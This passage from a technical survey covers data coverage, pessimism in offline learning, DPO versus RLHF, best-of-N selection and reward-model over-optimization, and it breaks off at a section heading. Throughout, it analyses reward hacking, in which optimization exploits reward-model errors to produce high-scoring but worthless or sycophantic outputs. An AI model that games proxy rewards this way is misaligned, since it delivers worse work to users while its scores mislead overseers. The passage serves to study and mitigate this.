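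Jin and colleagues extend the argument to tasks with many steps, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties expected along the best policy's path. In the linear case their penalty is a multiple of the uncertainty norm, so the data only need to cover the feature directions that the best policy uses.

Rashidinejad and colleagues show that with N ratings, the pessimistic learner's expected loss shrinks like √(C/N), apart from logarithmic factors, where C is the coefficient for the best action. The same guarantee holds when the learner is compared with any other action the data cover. Even if nobody judged the best response, the learner can still nearly match the best of the responses that people judged often.

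This is probably the strongest theoretical case for the judged-only approach, but it requires Γ to be at least as large as the actual error. Counting ratings gives a valid penalty when each action has its own ratings, but it can't reveal features that a reward model never learned. *Pointwise or Pairwise* also notes that pessimism is harder to implement than greedy choice.

Copying the most common action in the data seems a simpler way to stay within the judged set, but it can fail when the data covers several situations. Rashidinejad and colleagues find that it works extremely well with a single situation if the best action makes up more than half the data. With several situations, a dataset of mostly good responses can still contain mostly bad ones for certain prompts, and copying then repeats the bad ones however much data there is.

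Wider coverage does not always help a pessimistic learner. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained standard offline algorithms after replacing the true rewards with their negatives, random numbers or zeros. The resulting policies still did well on many benchmark datasets, often better than the policies that had collected the data. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, and robots trained on the wrong rewards stayed upright longer than those trained to imitate the data.

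This happened because pessimism kept the robots close to behavior in the data, which were already selective. People usually stop recording when a robot falls, so the long recordings show mostly successful behavior. Adding varied data would improve the best policy that could be learned with a correct reward, but it would also weaken this protection against a wrong reward. The protection depends on favorable selection, and the researchers warn that unfavorably selected data could lead to bad behavior even with the right reward.

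### Preference learning with and without fresh samples

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to DPO, which trains only on the judged pairs, and to RLHF, which also scores new responses from the current policy. Many researchers had treated the two methods as equivalent because both start from the same human judgments and were designed to optimize the same penalized objective.

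Suppose the reference policy produces only responses 1 and 2, and the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Another policy gives them 0.54 and 0.36 and puts the remaining 0.10 on response 3, which the reference policy never produces. With the reference policy fixed, the DPO loss for a comparison of responses 1 and 2 depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, which is 1.5 under both policies, so both have the same loss. A policy with probabilities of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.95 would have the same loss too.

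Song and colleagues prove that the problem persists even if the DPO policy's implied rewards must be accurate in absolute terms on the reference policy's outputs. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, moving 10% of the probability to response 3 changes the implied rewards of responses 1 and 2 by only about 0.01, but the KL divergence from the reference policy becomes infinite, and so does the loss under the penalized objective. They conclude that DPO needs global coverage, their term for all-policy coverage measured by the largest ratio.

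The infinite loss comes from the penalty and doesn't mean response 3 is bad. Nobody has judged response 3, and moving a tenth of the probability to it might raise the true reward. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty would be very large but finite. Still, DPO can move probability to response 3 without any evidence in its favor.

RLHF avoids this failure because it computes the penalty on responses from the current policy. When the policy writes response 3, the penalty is enormous, and training makes that response less likely. This requires no new human judgments. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β. The data then need to cover only the policies within that distance, which Song and colleagues call local coverage.

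Local coverage can still be poor, because a small KL divergence allows very large probability ratios. A policy could raise one response's probability by a factor of 5 × 10²¹, to 1%, with a KL divergence of only about 0.5. For this reason, Song and colleagues suspect that RLHF's usual penalty needs more than coverage of a single good policy, which is enough for explicit pessimism, but they don't prove it.

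The penalty makes a greedy learner safer than the examples above suggest. If scores run from 0 to 1, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective makes no response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before. That limit is about 2.7 when β is 1, but about 22,000 when β is 0.1. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that greedy choice can learn efficiently from a fixed set of comparisons without added pessimism, but the guarantee still depends on how well the dataset covers the relevant pair of policies.

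Song and colleagues tested their explanation by combining DPO with a penalty computed on the policy's own unlabeled samples. They trained models with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | DPO with sampled penalty | 46.4% | 27.1 |
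| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO with sampled penalty | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The combined method stayed closer to the reference policy and won more often, as the theory predicts. Its win rate was still lower than full RLHF's, so the penalty can't account for the whole difference. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better to new responses.

People can also judge the new samples, but then the dataset is no longer fixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, for a simple class of policies, coverage improves during training if each round of new comparisons is large enough. A learner with only the first policy's samples converges more slowly.

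### Extrapolating to a response nobody judged

The coverage coefficient treats each response as unrelated to the others. Song and colleagues ran a small synthetic experiment to see what happens when responses share features. They created 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers, and made the true reward a weighted sum of those numbers. They then generated 10,000 comparisons among only the first 50 responses, which did not include the best of the 100.

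Both DPO and the method that samples from the current policy made the best response more likely during training, but made the preferred responses in the data less likely on average. Developers had seen DPO lower the probability of preferred responses in real training and found it puzzling, since the loss appears to reward the opposite. Here the drop was desirable because the probability shifted to a better response that wasn't in the comparison data.

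A second test used 500 responses with no features in common, and compared only the first 250 with each other. DPO again raised the average probability of the unjudged responses, but this time the comparisons contained no information about them, so some could have been very bad.

In the first test, a policy that always gives the best response has an infinite coverage coefficient with respect to the judged responses, yet training correctly moved toward it. This was possible because the 50 judged responses spanned all 16 features, and that feature coverage is enough to determine the weights of a linear reward. The test was also easy, because the reward was linear, the learner knew the right features, and it had 625 comparisons for each weight. The second test removed the features but also changed the number of responses and the range of rewards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the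 features. Its outcome is still what one would expect, since without shared features, comparing two responses gives no information about a third.

### Different prompts and different outputs

Coverage can worsen because users send different prompts from the ones in the judged set, or because the policy answers the same prompts differently. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound that separates these causes without assuming a linear reward:

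$$\text{error in use}\le C_{\text{prompt}}\cdot C_{\text{policy}}\cdot\text{error in training}.$$

The error in use is the gap between the policy's average score and its average true reward. The error in training is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the kind of data it learned from. The prompt factor is the square root of a coverage coefficient that compares the prompts in use with the judged prompts. The policy factor is the square root of the coverage coefficient for outputs, at the prompt where that coefficient is largest.

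Suppose 90% of the judged prompts are everyday questions and 10% are medical, but users send equal numbers of each. The prompt factor is √(0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1), or about 1.67. If the policy behaves like Q in the earlier table, the policy factor is √25.5, or about 5.05.

The developer could correct the mix of prompts or have people judge some of Q's own outputs. The table compares these choices, assuming a training error of 0.1 in each case and scores from 0 to 1.

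| Judgments collected | Prompt factor | Policy factor | Limit on error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, reference outputs | 1.67 | 5.05 | 0.84 |
| Prompts matched to use, reference outputs | 1 | 5.05 | 0.50 |
| Original prompts, one-tenth of outputs from Q | 1.67 | 2.18 | 0.36 |
| Prompts matched to use, one-tenth of outputs from Q | 1 | 2.18 | 0.22 |

Taking a tenth of the outputs from Q helps so much because response C then makes up 5.9% of the data instead of 1%. In general, if a fraction f of the judged outputs comes from the new policy, that policy's coverage coefficient can't exceed 1/f. The shortages of C responses and of medical questions are separate, so collecting more medical questions, or more C responses to everyday questions, would fix only one of them.

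The policy factor depends on the worst prompt, so good coverage on most prompts doesn't lower it. A developer who cares about the bound would look for the prompts where training has changed the policy most and collect judgments there. Tang and colleagues don't work out how many judgments to collect. They point out that developers usually can't observe the error in training, because comparisons show which response people prefer but not its true reward.

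### Coverage of a real language model

Coverage can be hard to estimate even when developers can calculate how likely each language model is to write a given response. They can sample responses from the new policy, divide the new policy's probability for each by the reference policy's, and average the ratios, but rare responses can dominate the true average. Suppose the new policy gives one response a probability of 0.1%, and the reference policy gives it one in a billion. That response alone adds 1,000 to the coefficient, but a sample of 100 responses would miss it about 90% of the time. And if the judged outputs came from people or from another company's model, the developer may not know their probabilities.

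*The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies how much probability a pretrained model puts on high-quality responses. It finds that this kind of coverage determines whether later methods, such as drawing many responses and keeping the highest-scoring one, can succeed. The loss that developers usually track during pretraining can predict that success poorly, so it isn't a dependable substitute for measuring coverage.

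Even an exact coefficient could give a bound too pessimistic to be useful. By Jensen's inequality, the coefficient is at least e raised to the KL divergence. The summarization policies that Song and colleagues trained had KL divergences of about 27 to 69, so their coefficients were at least 5 × 10¹¹ and in one case at least 8 × 10²⁹. Even for the policy with the smallest divergence, the reward model's error on reference outputs would have to be below about 0.0000014, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the bound to rule anything out. That policy nevertheless won 46% of its comparisons.

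The bound is so loose because it allows for the reward model's errors to fall exactly on the outputs the new policy favors, as in the first example, where only C's score was wrong. A reward model whose scores were all 0.1 too high would have the same root-mean-square error, but its error on policy Q's outputs would be 0.1 instead of 0.5. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that average squared error may not be the best measure and that their bounds may therefore be conservative. A low coefficient together with a low error is good evidence that the scores will be accurate on average for the new policy's outputs. If the coefficient is high, the scores may still be accurate, depending on whether the reward model learned features that carry over to those outputs.

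## How optimization finds the reward model's errors

A reward model can be accurate on nearly every output of the reference policy and still fail once a system picks outputs for their high scores, because selection makes rare overrated outputs common. Best-of-N sampling is the simplest example. It draws N answers from the reference policy, scores each one, and returns the answer with the highest score. It involves no training, so any loss in quality comes from the selection.

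Suppose the answers to a prompt fall into three groups.

| Share of answers | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9.9% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

This reward model is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000, and it misranks only 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs. Real reward models are far worse. But best-of-N returns a worthless answer whenever the N draws include one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999^N. It returns a 0.5 answer only if all the draws are 0.5 answers, which has a probability of 0.9^N. The expected true reward is therefore

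$$0.8\cdot 0.999^N-0.3\cdot 0.9^N.$$

| N | Chance of a worthless answer | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 35 | 3.4% | 0.80 | 0.765 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.93 | 0.29 |

The early draws help because they usually turn up a 0.8 answer. By N = 35, the chance of having missed one is 2.5%, so more draws mostly raise the chance of finding a worthless answer. Past about 413 draws, the system does worse than one that returns a single random answer. A developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement throughout.

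*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value, and the overestimate is likely to be larger when there are more bidders.

### Which errors do damage

Optimizing against a reward model with a larger average error can do less damage. A model that added 0.1 to every true reward would have about three times the root-mean-square error of the model above, but best-of-N would still return the best of the N answers every time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses the same kind of example to argue that the damage depends on how the errors relate to the behavior that optimization favors.

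*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment that sorted prompts by whether the reward model tended to favor responses that agreed with a user's bias or responses that corrected it. As N grew, best-of-N selected responses that agreed with the user more often on the first group of prompts and less often on the second. The same selection procedure could thus make sycophancy worse or better, depending on the direction of the reward model's error.

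Errors confined to the highest scores can do a lot of harm. Khalaf and colleagues had a small language model write 60,000 responses to one prompt, then built a proxy that matched the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. They compared best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N responses, with a softer rule that picks one at random but is more likely to pick those with higher scores. They used true rewards to set how strongly the softer rule favored high scores. Even when only the top 5% of responses were affected, the softer rule yielded about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from roughly N = 50 onward.

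Besides rising and then falling, true reward can rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then rise as N grows, according to Khalaf and colleagues. They also state a theorem that any bounded true reward changes direction at most once, but this seems too general. If the example also included a one-in-a-million answer with a true reward of 1 and a score of 1.1, true reward would still peak near N = 35 and fall to about 0.01 at N = 10,000, but it would then climb to almost 1 at N = 10 million. Finding one peak therefore doesn't rule out another.

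### What a small squared error guarantees

Huang and colleagues ask how much a system can lose if all it knows about the reward model is its mean squared error, ε², on the reference policy's responses. In the example, ε² is 0.001. They define the loss as the gap in expected true reward between the system and some better policy whose coverage coefficient is C. For any method that works only by sampling from the reference policy and consulting the reward model, and for any attainable C of at least 16, they prove that there is a case where

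$$\text{loss}\ge\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

To see why no method can avoid this, suppose a prompt has 100 equally likely responses and the reward model scores each at 0.5. Ninety-nine are worth 0.5, but one is worth 1. The mean squared error is 0.25/100 = 0.0025, and a policy that always gives the best response has a coverage coefficient of 100, so the formula gives a loss of at least 0.125. Any method must give at least one of the responses no more than 1% of the time. If that response is the best one, the method loses at least 0.495, nearly four times the formula's figure. The reward model's only error is a score that is too low, so distrusting high scores wouldn't help.

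For best-of-N with scores between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors,

$$\text{loss}\lesssim\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

provided N is at least a constant times C log(1/ε). The term C log(1/ε)/N covers the risk that none of the N draws is good enough, and it shrinks as N grows. The term √(Nε²) covers reward hacking. Best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as likely as it was, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on a reward model's average error then gives √(Nε²). At N = 35, this limits the average overestimate in the example to 0.19, while the actual overestimate is 0.034. At N = 1,000, the limit is 1 and the actual figure is 0.63.

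With the best choice of N, the guaranteed loss shrinks like ε^(2/3) instead of ε, and Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N can't do better in general. If ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the general limit on performance falls by the same factor, but the guarantee for best-of-N improves only by a factor of about 100. This is because raising N, the only way to find rarer good answers, also raises the chance of finding overrated ones.

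Best-of-N does better if the better policy also has good coverage under C∞, which uses the largest probability ratio where C uses the average. Choosing N near C∞ log(1/ε) then brings the loss close to the general limit, with C∞ in place of C. In the three-group example, a policy that always gives a 0.8 answer makes each such answer 10.1 times as likely, so C and C∞ are both 10.1. The formula gives an N of about 10.1 × 3.45, or 35, the best value in the table. The match is partly luck, because the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor.

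### Stopping at an acceptable answer

Huang and colleagues' repair separates the two jobs. Their method, which they call inference-time pessimism, aims to give each response y the probability

$$\pi(y)=\rho(y)\cdot\max\!\left(0,\frac{r(y)-t}{\beta}\right),$$

where ρ is the reference policy, r is the score, and β sets the strength of the caution. The threshold t is whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy maximizes the expected score minus a penalty of β(C − 1)/2, where C is now the policy's own coverage coefficient. A response's probability grows only in proportion to the amount by which its score exceeds t, not exponentially as it does under the KL penalty.

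The system first draws N responses to estimate the threshold t. It then considers responses one at a time and accepts each with probability (r − t)/(r_max − t), where r is the response's score and r_max is the highest possible score. It never accepts a response that scores below t. It returns the first response it accepts. If it has accepted none after N tries, it draws one more and returns that.

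For the three-group example, the theory suggests a β of about √(ε²/C), or 0.01, which puts t at 0.702. The system then rejects every answer scored 0.5, accepts 33% of those scored 0.8, and accepts all those scored 1. It needs about 30 draws on average, returns a worthless answer 3% of the time, and gets an average true reward of 0.776. Allowing it a million draws changes almost nothing, because it stops at the first answer it accepts. Best-of-N with a million draws would almost certainly draw a worthless answer and return it.

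With β chosen this way, the loss is at most a constant times √(Cε²) however large N is, which matches the general limit. But the formula for β uses C and ε², which developers rarely know. In the example, a β of 0.0001 would raise the threshold to 0.9, and with enough draws the system would return only worthless answers.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where a response's true reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model at N = 8,192 for two of their four reward models, OASST (the smallest) and ArmoRM (the largest).

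| Base model | Best-of-N, OASST | Pessimism, OASST | Best-of-N, ArmoRM | Pessimism, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With OASST, best-of-N made all four base models less accurate than they were without selection, and pessimism prevented this. With ArmoRM, best-of-N had a higher average than pessimism every time. On Mistral-7B it led by more than 10 points, with standard errors of about 1.8. Pessimism therefore does worse than best-of-N when the reward model is good. The comparison somewhat favors pessimism, since the researchers chose the best β for it but held N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

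On two other benchmarks, many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because answers were scored as either right or wrong. If the best policy spreads its probability over the correct answers in proportion to the reference policy, C and C∞ are equal, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal. They expect a larger difference with finer grading, such as checking a whole proof instead of its final answer.

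### Measuring success by win rate

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) replies to that analysis, which Block also worked on. It replaces expected true reward with win rate, the probability that the chosen response beats a random response from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. In the three-group example, best-of-N has a win rate of 91% at N = 35 but only 35% at N = 1,000, where it usually loses to a single random draw.

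They also change the measure of the reward model's error. Their pairwise error, δ, is the share of random response pairs that the reward model ranks differently from the true reward, with half weight when only one of the two has a tie. It is 0.002 in the example. In place of the coverage coefficient they use excess mass, written E_M, which is the part of the better policy's probability that exceeds M times the reference policy's. Their bound on the loss in win rate for best-of-N is, up to constant factors,

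$$N\delta\log(1/\delta)+E_{N/\log(1/\delta)}.$$

The paper proves that every method faces some case where its loss is at least about Mδ + E_M, with M chosen to minimize this sum. The two expressions agree apart from the logarithm, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is essentially optimal for win rate.

Hacking remains at large N because Nδ log(1/δ) keeps growing. Sriraman and Block remove it by drawing N responses, keeping the top N/M by score, and returning one of those at random. They derive this rule by maximizing the score minus a penalty on the new policy's own excess mass. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, the system in the example picks at random from the top 50 answers. On average one of those is worthless, so the expected true reward is 0.98 × 0.8, or 0.784, compared with 0.29 for best-of-N. The expected true reward would stay at 0.784 with a much larger N and the same M.

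The developer still has to choose M. At M = 1,000, almost every answer in the top group would be worthless once N was large. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice when developers don't need protection against a large N.

The two papers are consistent because they make different assumptions about what counts as success and what is known about the reward model. Suppose the answers in the worst group are harmful, with a true reward of −100 instead of 0. The pairwise error is still 0.002, and the win rate at N = 35 is still 91%, because a loss counts the same whether the answer was slightly worse or far worse. But the squared error rises from 0.001 to about 10, and the expected true reward at N = 35 falls to −2.7, compared with 0.43 for a single draw. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error can't guarantee a small loss in expected reward.

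They argue for win rate because developers train most reward models on comparisons, which show the order of responses but not how far apart they are. Doubling every score changes the squared error, yet best-of-N still picks the same response. This argument is good for ordinary chat responses but much weaker when a few responses could do serious harm, because the guarantee doesn't limit how bad the losing responses are. For answers that are either right or wrong, the two measures of success are equivalent, and both papers find well-tuned best-of-N close to optimal.

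The guarantee also weakens when the opponent is not the reference policy, as in benchmarks that compare responses with a stronger model's. The hacking term can then grow by a factor as large as the highest ratio of the opponent's probability for a response to the reference policy's. That ratio could be enormous for long responses.

### The over-optimization curves

Researchers had often seen true reward fall under heavy optimization before anyone measured it carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the measurement affordable by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score of its responses.

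Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. The gain in gold score fitted two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results well up to N = 60,000. The formula is a parabola, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance.

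Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed and independent of a normally distributed true reward, the expected true reward rises by a fixed fraction of any gain in score. When the two have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a policy that raises the score by 2 raises the expected true reward by 1. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from, such as much longer answers.

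The effect of optimization also depends on how rare extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that when errors are light-tailed, meaning extreme errors are very rare, loosening the KL penalty can raise true reward without limit. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with no more true reward than the base model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they caution that future sources of reward may not be.

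In the 2022 experiments, larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings. They also kept their reward models fixed, whereas developers can retrain them during optimization.

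The decline from over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on comparisons, such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Its fitting error was half that of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length when they extrapolated, and correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimization.

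The decline does not always appear within the range that researchers test. For some combinations of base model and reward model, Huang and colleagues saw accuracy under best-of-N keep rising up to N = 8,192.

A larger reward model is not always better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used language models as judges to train a policy with 4 billion parameters. Among judges that answered directly, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, gave the best results, so a judge larger than the policy it trains can be useful. Among judges that reasoned before answering, one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 14 billion. A trend fitted across all 16 configurations estimates that doubling the size of a direct-answer judge adds 136 Elo points, or a win rate of about 69% in head-to-head comparisons.

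Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If K is the KL divergence allowed, n is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt, then no policy can gain more than

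$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pn)\}}.$$

The limit on KL divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it grows faster, the policy may over-optimize, and if it grows more slowly, the policy won't benefit fully from the data.

The test of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (n). For the smallest proxy, the peak gain followed the square root of log n with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for the square root of n and 0.571 for n itself. Log n fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and the two can't be distinguished from that proxy's data. Under either formula, returns diminish quickly. If the gain kept following the square root of log n, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and then improving by the same amount again would require about 1.2 billion comparisons.

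The mathematical model fits the results well, but it describes them more convincingly than it explains them. In the model, comparisons carry no information about responses that nobody compared, so the policy can gain only by choosing responses that were compared. But in the experiment, every test prompt was new and the gold model had compared none of the responses to these prompts, so the whole gain came from the proxies' extrapolation.

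## Lowering the value of uncertain cases

When a reward model scores a case that humans haven't judged, a system can lower the score to account for how little the data support it. This is called pessimism, and the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as the reverse of optimism, the usual strategy for systems that can gather new data. An optimistic system raises its estimates for unfamiliar actions so that it tries them and learns from the results. A system with a fixed dataset can't learn that way, so it lowers those estimates instead.

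### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for tasks with several steps, called pessimistic value iteration. It starts at the last step and works backward. For each situation, it does the following:

1. Estimate each action's immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows, which it has already calculated.
2. Subtract a penalty that is larger where there are less data about the action.
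3. Raise any negative result to zero, and cap any result at the highest total still attainable.
4. Choose the action with the highest result, and record that result as the value of the situation.

Suppose a one-step task has the three actions from the first section, and the penalty for each action is 1/√n, where n is the number of times people rated it.

| Action | Ratings | Estimate | Penalty | Result |
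|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0.90 | unlimited | 0 |

The system chooses A. B would overtake it only after more than 25 ratings with the same mean.

Penalties add up over several steps. Suppose an earlier action always leads to this choice, and 25 people gave that action a mean rating of 0.40. Its value after the penalty is 0.40 + 0.50 − 0.20, or 0.70, although the plain estimates for that action and A add up to 1.00. A long series of slightly unfamiliar actions can therefore score as badly as one very unfamiliar action.

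Ratings between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a penalty of 1/√n is at least two standard errors. Jin and colleagues' guarantee requires a somewhat larger penalty, because the penalty must be at least as large as the error for every action at once, with a probability the developer chooses. For A and B together, with 95% probability, Hoeffding's inequality gives a penalty of 1.48/√n. A's result is then 0.45 and B's is 0, so the choice is the same.

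A penalty that depends only on the number of ratings can be too harsh. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) recommends one that also depends on how much the outcomes vary. If ratings of A and B had a standard deviation of only 0.1, a penalty of two standard errors would be 0.02 for A and 0.10 for B, and B would win by 0.60 to 0.58. But B's four ratings are too few to measure a standard deviation reliably. Rigorous versions of this penalty add a term for that uncertainty, which would be large for B.

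In the table, the reward model's prediction for C makes no difference because the penalty counts only ratings of C itself. The system is in effect using the judged-only approach. For the predicted 0.90 to matter, the penalty has to reflect how much the system can learn about C from judgments of other actions, as the uncertainty norm does. C would then beat A's 0.50 whenever its penalty was below 0.40.

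Jin and colleagues prove a guarantee for a penalty of this kind and show that, in the worst case, no method can do much better. But their multiplier for the norm grows with the number of features times the number of steps. The final layer of a language model has thousands of features, so the multiplier their proof requires would push almost every score to zero. Developers have to choose a smaller multiplier by experiment, and the guarantee no longer applies.

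### What caution costs

Suppose C is worth 0.9 if the reward model extrapolated correctly and 0.1 if it didn't, and let p be the probability that it did. C's expected value is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which is higher than A's 0.60 when p is above 0.625. If C is instead worth −10 when the extrapolation is wrong, its expected value is 0.9p − 10(1 − p), and p has to be above about 0.97 for C to beat A. Both thresholds are higher against B, if its mean rating of 0.70 is accurate.

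| Value of C if the prediction is wrong | p needed to prefer C to A | p needed to prefer C to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| −10 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

If p is 0.9, a system that chooses A over C gives up 0.22 per decision on average in the first row and avoids an average loss of 0.79 in the second. Pessimistic value iteration with the count-based penalty chooses A in both rows, because its calculation uses neither p nor the size of the loss from a mistake. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 can't represent a loss of 10, so the developer has to supply that information separately.

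The reward model doesn't supply p either. The methods below try to estimate something like it, usually by measuring how unfamiliar a case is.

### Ensembles of reward models

One common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty is to train several models and see how much they disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and found that they often gave their top scores to different responses. Combining reward models into ensembles generalized better than using single models, and worked best when the members had different seeds in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Policies trained against the ensembles still hacked the reward in several ways, because all the members made similar errors.

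*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the error of a group of judges into a part specific to each judge and a part they share. Averaging the scores cancels out the specific parts, which cause disagreement, but leaves the shared part, which causes none. A shared error is harmless if it raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, since the ranking stays the same, but optimization can exploit it if it varies between responses. For example, three reward models might score response C at 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 because all three overrate long answers. Taking the lowest score would still give C 0.88, even if its true value is 0.1.

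The earlier example with accuracy and length shows how this can happen without any bias in the ratings. Because the two were equal in every judged answer, ordinary gradient training changes both weights by the same amount. If every model starts with weights of (0, 0), every model ends at (0.5, 0.5) and gives the unjudged answer (0, 10) a score of 5. The models agree on this score even though the ratings don't constrain it. If the two starting weights differ by up to 0.2 in either direction, the scores range from 4 to 6. This disagreement comes from how the developer initialized the models, which may partly explain why varying the initial training helped Eisenstein and colleagues.

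*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of whether using several evaluators could prevent reward hacking on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A policy trained on the combined judgment of several language models improved at first. With longer training, the combined reward kept rising while the accuracy of the answers fell, as had happened with a single evaluator. The policy had evidently found wrong answers that all the evaluators rated highly.

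### Reward models that output a distribution

Developers also have to decide how to turn disagreement into a score. They can use the average of the members' scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They start with a reward model that outputs a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single number. An imaginary adversary may replace that distribution with a worse one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The worst result the adversary can achieve is

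$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

The result approaches the average reward as β grows and the lowest possible reward as β approaches zero. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose β is 0.1 and the distribution for C has a mean of 0.90. With a standard deviation of 0.2, C's effective reward is 0.70, so C still ranks above A. With a standard deviation of 0.3, C's effective reward falls to 0.45, and C ranks below A. The ranking can therefore depend on what the model has learned about similar actions, which the count-based penalty didn't allow.

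The formula is more cautious when β is smaller. If C is worth either 0.9 or 0.1 and A is known to be worth 0.60, the formula favors C only when p is above 0.71 with β at 1, and above 0.99 with β at 0.1. The threshold for the best average result was 0.625. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF, which saves the developer from choosing a second number. Weakening the KL penalty then automatically increases caution about rewards. They acknowledge that the two numbers have different purposes and needn't be equal.

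All of this depends on calibration, meaning that the model's stated spread matches its actual errors. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary training on comparisons harms calibration, because a pair that 51% of judges would rank one way gets the same kind of label as a pair that 99% would. An ensemble gives a rough estimate of the spread at best. With five members, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance. The paper contains no experiments, so it is more useful for seeing what each rule assumes than for choosing between the rules.

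### Penalizing rare responses more heavily

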